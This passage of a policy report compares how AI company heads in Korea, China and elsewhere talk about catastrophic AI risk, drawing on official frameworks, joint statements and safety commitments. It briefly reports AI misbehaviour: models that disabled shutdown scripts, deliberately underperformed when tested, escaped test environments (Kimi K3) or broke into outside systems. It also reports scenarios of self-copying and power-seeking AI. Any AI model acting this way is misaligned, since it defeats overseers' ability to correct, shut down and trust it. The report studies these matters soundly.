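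|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Kim Sung-hoon | Upstage (trains models) | Korea should get self-evolving AI first, then consider slowing down | Deferral |
| 14 September 2026 | Lim Woo-hyung and Lee Hong-lak | LG AI Research (trains models) | Development must continue; companies should take more care over release | Quiet |
| 14 September 2026 | Lee Jung-soo | Flitto (language data) | Safety checks have fallen far behind AI's progress | Acknowledgement at most |
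| May to July 2026 | Chey Tae-won | SK Group (chips and other businesses) | Korea needs speed, scale and safety, or it will depend on others | Quiet |
| April and October 2026 | Choi Soo-yeon | Naver (trains models) | AI is social infrastructure; small companies should be able to use it | Quiet |
| None traced | Heads | Kakao, Samsung | None | Unclassed |
| None traced | Mukesh Ambani | Reliance (conglomerate) | None | Unclassed |
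| None traced | Nandan Nilekani (chairman) | Infosys (services) | None | Unclassed |
| None traced | Sridhar Vembu (chief scientist) | Zoho (software) | None | Unclassed |
| None traced | Bhavish Aggarwal | Krutrim (trains models) | None | Unclassed |
| None traced | Founders | Sarvam AI (trains models) | None | Unclassed |
| None traced | Chief executive | TCS (services) | None | Unclassed |

None of the heads of the five Korean companies with a traced statement warned of catastrophe. If the heads of Kakao and Samsung both turned out to have warned, the Korean share would be two out of seven, or 29%. Adding the six Indian companies would raise the possible maximum to eight out of thirteen, or 62%. For now, the Korean evidence supports a low value of O, the share of company heads outside the United States and China who warn. India should stay out of the calculation.

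The most important Korean evidence is that Kim treated the danger as a problem for later, much as Eric Xu of Huawei had two weeks earlier. From Xu's remark alone, we might suspect that he was repeating what Beijing wanted to hear. But Kim made much the same argument in a democracy, to an audience that had gathered to discuss slowing down.

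## China: what company heads have said and left unsaid

The Chinese government treats loss of control over AI as a real risk and has published warnings about it since 2024, but it also publicly rejects the American appeals to slow down. A Chinese executive who warns about runaway AI is therefore echoing the president, but would contradict the foreign ministry by endorsing Amodei's plan.

### The official position

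The main official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. A standards committee, TC260, writes it under the direction of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, that version contained China's first explicit scenario of such an escape. The committee wrote that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

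In 2024 the committee gave the scenario little prominence, listing it among AI's indirect effects alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use and students' overreliance on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second edition, in September 2025, was more dramatic, with China Daily quoting its warning of "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" that might come before the bid for power. The committee also added a principle about preventing loss of control, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this meant risks to human survival.

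Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took the second edition as a sign of growing concern. However, the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, because it considers this unlikely to happen soon.

The third edition of TC260's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The second edition had appeared at the same annual event, so the date was almost certainly a coincidence, but the overlap with Amodei's essay is striking. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance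 about whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. A separate box describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example looks very much like the attack on Hugging Face, although the committee doesn't name anyone.

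Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because of two developments, self-improving AI and that attack. TC260 looked at the same developments and kept innovation as its first priority. It wants monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and it proposes to study common rules for "catastrophic" AI risks. It also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software, whereas Amodei regards those controls as part of his safety plan.

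The committee is more cautious about open-weight models than Mensch, who told TIME he saw no risk in releasing them. It warns that others can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer can't fix every copy. Many Chinese laboratories release their models with open weights.

In July, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should be "always under human control" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, 2026). He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to the race to superintelligence, begins its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) with this speech and takes such statements as evidence that China wants to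 coordinate. Xi probably does want some kind of international framework, but he didn't ask anyone to slow down, and his comparison suggests that he wouldn't.

Chinese officials and state media were hostile to the American appeals. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily compared the American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA reports that the state security minister had written a day earlier that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

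Guo sounded quite different on 15 September. Asked again about the American warnings, he said that AI was developing at an "incredible speed" and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it "getting out of control". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) also quotes him as saying no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He hadn't changed his mind overnight, since his first answer was about the Americans rather than about AI.

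China has also been willing to hold back products. CNA notes that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules. The government objects to Americans setting the pace, not to every delay. A Chinese company head could therefore use Xi's own vocabulary to call for stricter limits on dangerous models, without mentioning Amodei.

### Eric Xu of Huawei

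Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, is the only head of a large Chinese technology company found to have responded publicly to the call for a slowdown. He spoke to reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September.

According to The Standard, he said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, so they may see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers might have to build faster until they "could also feel the risks". He added that the country should balance development against risk.

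Xu defers to the Americans, saying that the people who can see the danger are in another country. He doesn't call the danger unreal or question the Americans' motives; Mensch and Huang would not concede that much. He hedges nearly every sentence with "maybe" or "I think", so it would be wrong to treat his remarks as a worked-out doctrine.

Xu's premise has some merit. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were weak, and Xu could cite him if Chinese models were still at that stage. But engineers at Chinese laboratories say they are months or somewhat more behind the Americans, which puts their models much closer to those that worry Amodei than to those of 2023.

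There is also direct evidence against Xu. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CNA. The escape was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and outside researchers reported it. But it was the same type of behaviour, and it happened a month before Xu suggested that Chinese developers might be unable to perceive it.

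The bigger weakness is his conclusion. A developer who can't yet see a danger can learn about it from those who can. OpenAI promised that same week to disclose unexpected behaviour by its models regularly, and TC260 had just filled a text box with examples from industry reports. Building a more powerful model to experience its risks is an expensive way to get that information and, if the Americans are right, a dangerous one. Stan points out that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, but she was describing a difference between the two countries, and in the remarks quoted she doesn't recommend that China speed up.

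Huawei trains models, but it mainly supplies computing equipment, so Xu's position is closer to Huang's than to Altman's. American export controls have made Huawei the main domestic source of the hardware that Chinese laboratories need for advanced models, and faster development brings it more orders. Xu said on the same day that Huawei already couldn't make enough equipment to meet demand, so he had no immediate need to seek more business, but a national slowdown in AI development would not help him.

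Huawei also expects as many as 900 billion AI agents to be active by 2035, roughly 100 for every person on earth, and calls their security a crucial technology. Someone who expects that many agents has good reason to care about ones that disobey, whatever he thinks of today's Chinese models.

### Zhipu: a signature in 2024 and a plan in 2026

The closest thing to an American-style warning from the head of a Chinese lab is more than two years old. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), signed a statement in Beijing with Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton. The signatories said that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within their lifetimes, and they proposed red lines that no system should cross. Zhang's signature counts as a warning by the same standard as Altman's in 2023, because he acknowledged the possibility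 of extinction and called for action.

Zhang also spoke in Seoul that May, when an international AI summit was held there and Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments. The speech is weaker evidence than the signature because safety was the host's topic. We can't tell from either how he would have answered Amodei in 2026.

One of the Beijing red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In July 2026, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, announced a two-year plan that includes self-improving AI.

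Tang set out Zhipu AI's "Touch High Plan" in a letter to staff dated 11 July, "The Giant Wave Has Arrived". The plan has four aims: AI that can carry out very long tasks, large teams of agents that work without supervision, models that train themselves, and what he calls extreme safety governance. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*.

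The third aim matters most here. Tang thinks good human-written data is running out, so Zhipu would use computing power to make new data, partly by having AI systems compete against each other. It would also let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment. The purpose is to keep the physical limits of human engineers from holding back the speed of AI's development, according to National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (2026). Zhipu could argue that it respects the 2024 red line as long as people approve each step, but that approval is likely to mean less as engineers slow the system less. Models also got out of test environments in both the Hugging Face attack and the Kimi K3 case.

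etnet's *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎，直指AGI下一個技術高地* reports that Tang considers the move from AGI to superintelligence irreversible. He borrows an argument from Google DeepMind that superintelligence could arrive even if no single model ever became cleverer than a person. If the number of human-level AI systems that can run at once starts at 1,000 and grows tenfold a year, it will reach 100 million after five years. These systems would all share the same underlying model and could freely copy one another's experience, so as a group they would amount to a superintelligence. Anyone worried about control would want to know who supervises so many systems.

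Tang takes safety seriously, at least in the letter. He wrote that constraints must become firmer as capability grows, and he rejected safety filters added to a model from outside. Zhipu would instead build human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's values as axioms, so that it would work for human welfare and stay loyal to the law, according to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*. That would be especially useful for an open-weight model, because users can remove a filter. But nobody has yet shown how to put values into a neural network so firmly that further training can't change them. Loyalty to national law is also about political control as much as human survival, the same ambiguity that Arcesati noticed in the Chinese word for "controllable".

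To check whether the values have taken hold, Zhipu plans to study how a model's internal workings produce its decisions. Chinese reports put the spending on the order of ten billion without naming a currency. OhmyNews takes this to mean yuan, or about $1.5 billion, while Mint reports "billions of dollars". Either would be an enormous amount for Zhipu, whose August results show revenue of about 825 million yuan from its open platform and API, a twelfth of ten billion (Zhipu, 2026). Its market value was over HK$700 billion, so it could conceivably raise the money. The spending is a promise in a letter rather than a budget, so it will be worth checking how much Zhipu has spent by the summer of 2028.

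None of these accounts quotes Tang on mass death or on AI that people can't stop. He promises stronger constraints for stronger models, which implies that the models could be dangerous without them, so the letter is at most an acknowledgement of danger. The Korean headline calls him chief executive, but he is the chief scientist, the post Pachocki holds at OpenAI. Tang and Amodei agree that self-improving AI is close, but Amodei gives that as a reason to slow down, while Tang has made self-improving AI a company target.

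### Laboratories that aim for AGI

Zhipu is open about wanting AGI. In January, on the day it listed its shares in Hong Kong, Tang told staff in a letter that its only goal had always been to let machines think like people, though he admitted that nobody, including Zhipu, could define AGI precisely. 21st Century Business Herald printed the letter in *智谱上市首日，唐杰发内部信* (2026). By August, Zhipu had given shareholders a formula in which AGI's commercial value equals the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the amount of text that models process.

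Yan Junjie, who founded and runs MiniMax, set the same goal in a letter to staff on 10 July 2026, saying he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. He also pledged personal shares worth 4% of the company to long-serving contributors and another 1% to open-source developers. National Business Daily reports no comment from him about danger. It notes that both letters appeared as early investors in the two companies were becoming free to sell their shares, and Yan's was partly a response to a volatile share price. A founder in that position has a reason to talk about a grand long-term goal, so the letters are better evidence of what these companies tell investors than of what their founders believe about the future.

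Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says very little in public. Tang recalled in January that when he talked to Liang in 2023, as Liang was starting the company, he hadn't realised how devoted Liang was to AGI. In a Chinese interview in 2024, Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He is not known to have said anything about catastrophe. Chen Deli, one of his senior researchers, told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but Chen was talking mostly about jobs, and he doesn't run DeepSeek.

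In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was now a certainty but only a beginning, and that the final goal was superintelligence. The last stage of his roadmap was AI that improves itself and surpasses people. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son had been making similar promises in Tokyo for over a year. Both men were promoting spending on computing power, and on this evidence Wu counts as quiet about catastrophe.

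Yang Zhilin of Moonshot addressed the danger more directly than any of them. At AGI-Next, the January 2026 gathering where Tang also spoke, he described asking his company's chatbot, Kimi, whether people should continue to develop this kind of AI, given that it might one day threaten humanity. Kimi answered that giving up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people should control the risks without letting fear stop them. Yang presented this approvingly. It's an odd way to state a position, because he left the argument to a chatbot whose maker would obviously prefer that answer. But he acknowledged the possible threat to humanity himself, on stage, and then argued for carrying on.

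### Companies with other aims

At a technology fair in Paris in May 2024, Robin Li of Baidu said that AGI was more than ten years away and that his own fear was that AI would improve too slowly. He was talking about timing. He neither discussed catastrophe nor dismissed it, and he didn't say that a more capable AI would be safe. He may have changed his mind since then.

We found no statement in which Pony Ma of Tencent or Liang Rubo of ByteDance describes AGI as a personal aim or mentions catastrophe, so we leave both men unclassified. Because both companies have large AI research teams, the lack of statements may reflect how rarely the two men give interviews more than what their companies are trying to build.

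### An investor's warning

The strongest Chinese warning of September 2026 came from Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. He used to run the software company Kingsoft, and he founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. He had signed the Beijing statement in 2024.

In an interview at a forum in Singapore, Zhang said that spending on AI safety was far from adequate and that researchers should put more effort into testing models than into making them more capable. The attack on Hugging Face troubled him because nobody had designed the model to do harm. He wanted international supervision of AI but thought it would be harder than supervising nuclear weapons, because satellites and earthquake sensors can't detect software. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he told Yicai Global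 (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026).

A Chinese business news service published this two weeks after the foreign ministry's remark about fearmongering. Zhang accepted that a country that pauses might fall behind, but said this was the wrong way to think about AI. On this point he is close to Amodei, though he doesn't name him or endorse his plan. Zhang doesn't count towards the Chinese share of company heads who warn, because he no longer runs a company that builds AI.

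### Who has said what

| Date | Head | Company | AGI as a stated aim | Statement | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zhang Peng | Zhipu (trains models) | Yes | Signed a statement naming existential risk and red lines | Warning |
| 11 July 2026 | Tang Jie (chief scientist) | Zhipu (trains models) | Yes | Models that train themselves, with "extreme safety governance" | Acknowledgement at most |
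| January 2026 | Yang Zhilin | Moonshot (trains models) | Yes | AI might threaten humanity, but fear shouldn't stop development | Acknowledgement |
| 10 July 2026 | Yan Junjie | MiniMax (trains models) | Yes | No salary until AGI | Quiet |
| September 2025 | Wu Yongming | Alibaba (trains models; cloud computing) | Yes, and superintelligence | AGI is certain and only a beginning | Quiet |
| 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek (trains models) | Yes | AGI within our lifetimes; none traced on catastrophe | Unclassed |
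| May 2024 | Robin Li | Baidu (trains models; search) | No | AGI is over ten years away; progress may be too slow | Quiet |
| None traced | Pony Ma | Tencent (trains models; internet services) | Not traced | None | Unclassed |
| None traced | Liang Rubo | ByteDance (trains models; internet services) | Not traced | None | Unclassed |
| 17 September 2026 | Eric Xu | Huawei (computing equipment) | Not traced | Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks | Deferral |
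| September 2026 | Ray Von | OpenPie (business tools) | Not traced | The debate is overblown | Dismissal |
| September 2026 | Renjie Guo | Start-up founder | Not traced | The warnings came once China had built superior AI | Dismissal |

Excluding Tang, who is a chief scientist, one of the eleven company heads (9%), Zhang Peng, has warned of catastrophe. The share is zero if only statements from 2026 count. If all three unclassified heads turned out to have warned of it too, the share would be four in eleven, or 36%, still less than half the American figure.

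We found answers to the slowdown call from three of the eleven company heads. Xu treated the danger as a matter for later, and Von and Guo dismissed the warnings. None of the three runs any of the five laboratories whose heads name AGI as their aim. Four of those laboratories declined to comment to CNBC, and we found no answer from the fifth, DeepSeek.

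## Signatures, company documents and executive surveys by country

Quotations partly reflect the interests of reporters, who choose whom to quote and what to ask. Joint statements avoid some of this problem because everyone who signs one accepts the same words, so we can count signatories from different countries without judging how alarmed each of them sounded. A signature is good evidence of what someone is willing to say. We can infer little from a missing name, because the person may have declined for another reason, such as disliking the organisers.

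### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the one-sentence statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in May 2023. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center sorted signatories into AI scientists and "other notable figures" and checked each of them by email or personal contact. It is unclear whom the Center invited to sign.

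The table counts chief executives and co-chief executives of companies whose main product is AI. It leaves out investors, heads of non-profits and heads of other technology companies, such as Asana's Dustin Moskovitz. The names come from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which has many hundreds of signatories, so the numbers are minimums.

| Country | At least | Company heads |
|---|---|---|
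| United States | 7 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (then Inflection AI), Kanjun Qiu (Generally Intelligent), Andrew Critch (Encultured AI), Anant Bhardwaj (Instabase) |
| Britain | 4 | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Marc Warner (Faculty), Connor Leahy (Conjecture), Karim Beguir (InstaDeep) |
| Germany | 1 | Torsten Reil (Helsing) |
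| Japan | 1 | Ryota Kanai (Araya) |
| South Korea | 1 | Younghyun Chung (Corca) |
| China, France, India | None found | |

At least seven AI company heads outside the United States and China have signed a warning about extinction. Reil, one of the European heads with no traced remarks on catastrophe, signed it in 2023. So did Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, though his remarks in 2026 were milder. The lack of a French company head among them means little, since Mistral was only just starting.

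We can't simply count these seven people in O, the share of company heads outside the two countries who warn. We included them because they signed, but included the people in the earlier tables because they run prominent companies. Hundreds of heads of similar small companies didn't sign, so counting only those who did would make warnings look far more common than they are. The signatures do rule out the strongest version of the norm explanation, in which only the heads of a few American laboratories ever warn.

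A count based only on this statement would miss Elon Musk, the American who has warned about AI the longest. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies, lists two of Musk's co-founders as signatories in its notes for xAI, but not Musk. Yet in September 2023 he told senators that there was some chance "above zero" that AI would kill everyone.

#### The Chinese zero

The organisers reached people in China, and those who signed included Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime; and a research scientist at ByteDance. Brian Tse also signed, but the organisation he runs, Concordia AI, works on AI safety and doesn't build general models. No head of a Chinese company that builds such models signed.

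Japan and South Korea produced two signatures between them, and China produced none. If we had expected two from China as well, and people decided independently, we would see none about one time in seven. China's AI industry is larger than the other two combined, so perhaps we should have expected four, in which case we would see none less than 2% of the time. These expected numbers are guesses, though, and the organisers may have known more founders in Tokyo than in Beijing. The lack of Chinese signatures is modest evidence that something specific to China was holding company heads back in 2023.

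It did not hold all of them back for long, since Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement ten months later.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, wrote and circulated a much more demanding statement, as Fortune (2025) reported. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement's introduction names human extinction and loss of control among the dangers.

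The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures. About 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, so the organisers evidently wanted the general public to sign as well as experts. We therefore can't infer anything about executives from the total.

The Future of Life Institute's index notes cover five American companies and three Chinese ones. Zhang Peng, who runs one of the Chinese laboratories, is the only company head they record as signing the 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. The institute organised that statement, so it should know who signed. The notes list several American company heads as signatories of the 2023 statement.

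That doesn't mean Zhang is more worried than Amodei. The American lab heads who warn of catastrophe want to build very powerful AI carefully, and a ban would forbid what several of them are trying to do. A ban might also restrict a trailing lab less than a leading one, because the leading lab would reach the prohibited level first.

Zhang's company, Zhipu, has since moved in the opposite direction with its plan for self-improving AI. Zhipu hasn't explained the plan as a way to keep up with competitors until a ban applies to everyone, which would be consistent with supporting a ban.

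Zhang's signature is still the most recent warning traced to the head of a Chinese laboratory, about a year and a half newer than the Beijing statement. It is also evidence against a strong version of the constraint explanation, because a Chinese chief executive was able to sign a foreign campaign group's text supporting a ban on the technology his industry was pursuing.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

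On 28 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's slowdown call, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on pacing AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical tools or the institutions to slow everyone down together. They asked for those tools to be developed, but not for anyone to use them immediately. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

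A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Almost half of the names came from Anthropic although Google employs far more people, so willingness to sign differed even more than the number of signatures. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. They had no government censor to fear, but some presumably worried about their current or future employers. People in China may have the same reasons for caution, in addition to any political ones.

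None of the employers identified on the list is Chinese, Japanese, South Korean or Indian, and the only signatory from Mistral is anonymous. The list isn't a fair test of opinion abroad, because the letter is addressed to the US government, and an engineer in China who signed it would have been asking a rival government to organise the control of AI.

These are employees' signatures, so most don't count in a comparison of company heads, though Amodei's does. Altman said in a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). So Altman was moving towards a slowdown before Amodei published his essay.

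Anthropic and OpenAI backed the letter. Anthropic welcomed the agreement that ways to slow AI down are needed. OpenAI was more careful about timing, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Google did not immediately answer CNN's request for comment, and Meta declined to comment.

Meta declined to comment on the warning even though Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division, had signed it and had written of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Five Chinese companies also declined to comment to CNBC in September. A company can decline to comment on a warning that its own senior researchers support, so we shouldn't read too much into the Chinese refusals.

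### What companies have promised

Companies have also signed commitments about how they will develop AI. The table lists the original signatories of the Seoul text, well-known early signatories of the European text and, for the Chinese text, the four companies named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

| Text | Companies by country | Loss of control |
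|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics. United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute. Canada: Cohere. France: Mistral. China: Zhipu | Not named; each company decides which severe risks are intolerable |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, China, December 2024 | China: 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek | Not in the quoted pledges, which cover testing and "alignment checks" |
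| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter, July 2025 | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. France: Mistral. Germany: Aleph Alpha. Canada: Cohere | Named as one of four risks that companies must address |

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set limits for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Nine of the companies are American, one is Chinese, and none is Japanese or Indian. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, which probably helps explain why two Korean companies signed. The Chinese company, Zhipu, signed even though its government did not join the governments' own statement at the summit, as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

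Chinese companies made their commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. In July 2025 the organisers updated the text, and five more companies signed. The new version mentions the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Abuse requires a person with bad intentions, so the phrase doesn't cover an AI system that escapes control by itself.

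The same month, Concordia AI and the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a more explicit document, a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development. The two organisations offered it as a model for companies to adopt, so it isn't evidence of what any company head believes.

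#### Mistral and the European code

In the European code, loss of control means people can't reliably direct AI systems or shut them down. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk based on what their models can do. At least one tier has to describe abilities that no current model has, and companies must estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

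By signing, Mistral agreed to treat a failure to shut down an AI as a risk that needs assessing, although its head, Mensch, dismisses the danger by arguing that an AI can be switched off. If Mensch really thought the idea meaningless, Mistral would struggle to write that part of its safety plan.

The contradiction is less damaging than it looks, because signing the voluntary code is a convenient way for a company to show that it meets the EU AI Act's binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in some other way. Mistral may have signed to reduce its legal costs. Its signature shows that it can accept the rule, but is little evidence of whether Mensch privately fears AI.

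Meta refused to sign any of the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. By this measure, Europe's most prominent critic of the warnings has accepted more formal duties on loss of control than Meta, one of the largest American companies.

#### The influence of law

American companies' safety documents are also becoming less informative about what their leaders believe. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control. Chinese rules focus more on content and security. If American documents mention loss of control more often than Chinese ones from now on, that will be partly because the law requires it.

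The legal threshold for catastrophe is also fairly low. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe as one that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with the California law. This is far short of extinction, so a company can publish a long document on "catastrophic risk" without discussing what Altman and Amodei warn about.

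### The AI Safety Index

One of the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index covers how companies and their leaders talk about extreme risks. In its notes from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute describes each company in words:

| Company | Country | The company's own communication | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Regular and unprompted | Regular and unprompted |
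| OpenAI | United States | Sometimes | Sometimes; Altman more optimistic than before |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Rarely | Hassabis regularly; Google's leaders do not |
| xAI | United States | Nothing public | Musk has often raised concerns |
| Meta | United States | Rarely | Rarely |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Nothing on extreme risks | Increasingly active |
| DeepSeek | China | Researchers and policy staff increasingly active | Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public |
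| Alibaba Cloud | China | Rarely | Rarely |

The American companies differ from one another about as much as they differ from the Chinese ones. The institute describes Meta in nearly the same words as Alibaba. Only Anthropic gets the institute's strongest description for both the company and its leaders. At xAI, only Musk has spoken about catastrophe.

Google's leaders talk about AI risk differently. Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks, but Sundar Pichai, who runs Google as a whole, told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". That remark is closer to Robin Li's fear of slow progress than to anything Hassabis has said. If we count Pichai instead of Hassabis as Google's representative, the number of American laboratory heads who warn of extreme risks falls from four to three.

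Altman changed both his tone and his position on regulation before he endorsed the slowdown in 2026. In 2023 he urged the Senate to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

The indicator has several weaknesses. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, and it counts signing its own statement as evidence of good communication. The sources it links to for this indicator are overwhelmingly in English, so it could easily miss a speech in Chinese. Much of the material is a recap from the summer of 2025, more than a year before the slowdown call. These notes cover only American and Chinese companies, so they can't show whether Chinese companies are unusually quiet compared with Japanese or French ones. They also measure what companies say, and a company could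 do well on that while running poor safety tests.

### Prospectuses and executive surveys

The comparison here does not include prospectuses, in which companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic priced its shares in November. OpenAI has postponed its listing. The first three companies' prospectuses would be worth comparing to see whether each company treats loss of control as a danger to the public or only as a source of lawsuits, new rules and bad publicity.

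Even a clear difference between them would need careful interpretation, because lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company from investors who later claim they weren't warned. Mentioning a remote disaster has almost no downside, and American lawyers in particular tend to mention everything. An alarming paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus would be weaker evidence than Amodei's essays, which he chose to write.

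The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveys executives in more than a hundred countries. It asks them to pick from a long list the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. One option is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The survey is useful for this comparison because executives all answer the same question and don't have to do so in public.

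The question is too broad to help much. The AI option covers harm to individuals, businesses and economies as well as to humanity, so an executive who picks it may be thinking of job losses. Another might fear extinction in ten years but not pick the AI option because the question covers only two years. Most of those surveyed run ordinary businesses. A high ranking for AI in a country would show that its business leaders worry about AI in some form, but not what share of them warn of catastrophe.

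### Where documents and speech disagree

Company documents and signatures mostly match what Altman and Amodei say. Their companies endorsed the employees' letter and signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code. Alibaba's chief executive says little about extreme risks, and the company's own publications likewise rarely discuss them.

Company documents and executives' own statements differ mostly at companies whose heads don't warn of catastrophe. Mistral has agreed to assess a danger that Mensch dismisses, and Naver included human disempowerment in its 2024 framework although its chief executive has no reported remarks on the subject. At Zhipu, by contrast, Zhang Peng signed warnings, but the company's own publications didn't mention extreme risks. Counting only speeches or only documents would have misrepresented each of these companies.

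DeepSeek's position is the hardest to determine. Liang Wenfeng has made no known statement about catastrophe, but Zhang and colleagues report that his company has tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. Self-copying is part of the scenario that Chinese standards officials described in 2024, so DeepSeek may have been following their lead. Even so, the company apparently took the possibility seriously enough to test for it.

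Liang's silence also may not reflect his opinion, because Beijing told DeepSeek "not to engage with the media without approval", according to a 2025 Reuters report that the Future of Life Institute cites. This supports the constraint explanation more directly than the cases of Jack Ma and Manus do, because it concerns what an AI laboratory may say in public. But the instruction covers every subject, so it would equally explain why Liang doesn't give interviews about chips.

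## Why some company heads warn: nationality, position or business interest

An order from Beijing may explain why Liang Wenfeng gives no interviews, but it can't explain why Altman warns about catastrophe while Zuckerberg, whose company is also in the San Francisco Bay Area, doesn't. The table lists each main speaker's latest known position alongside traits that might explain it.

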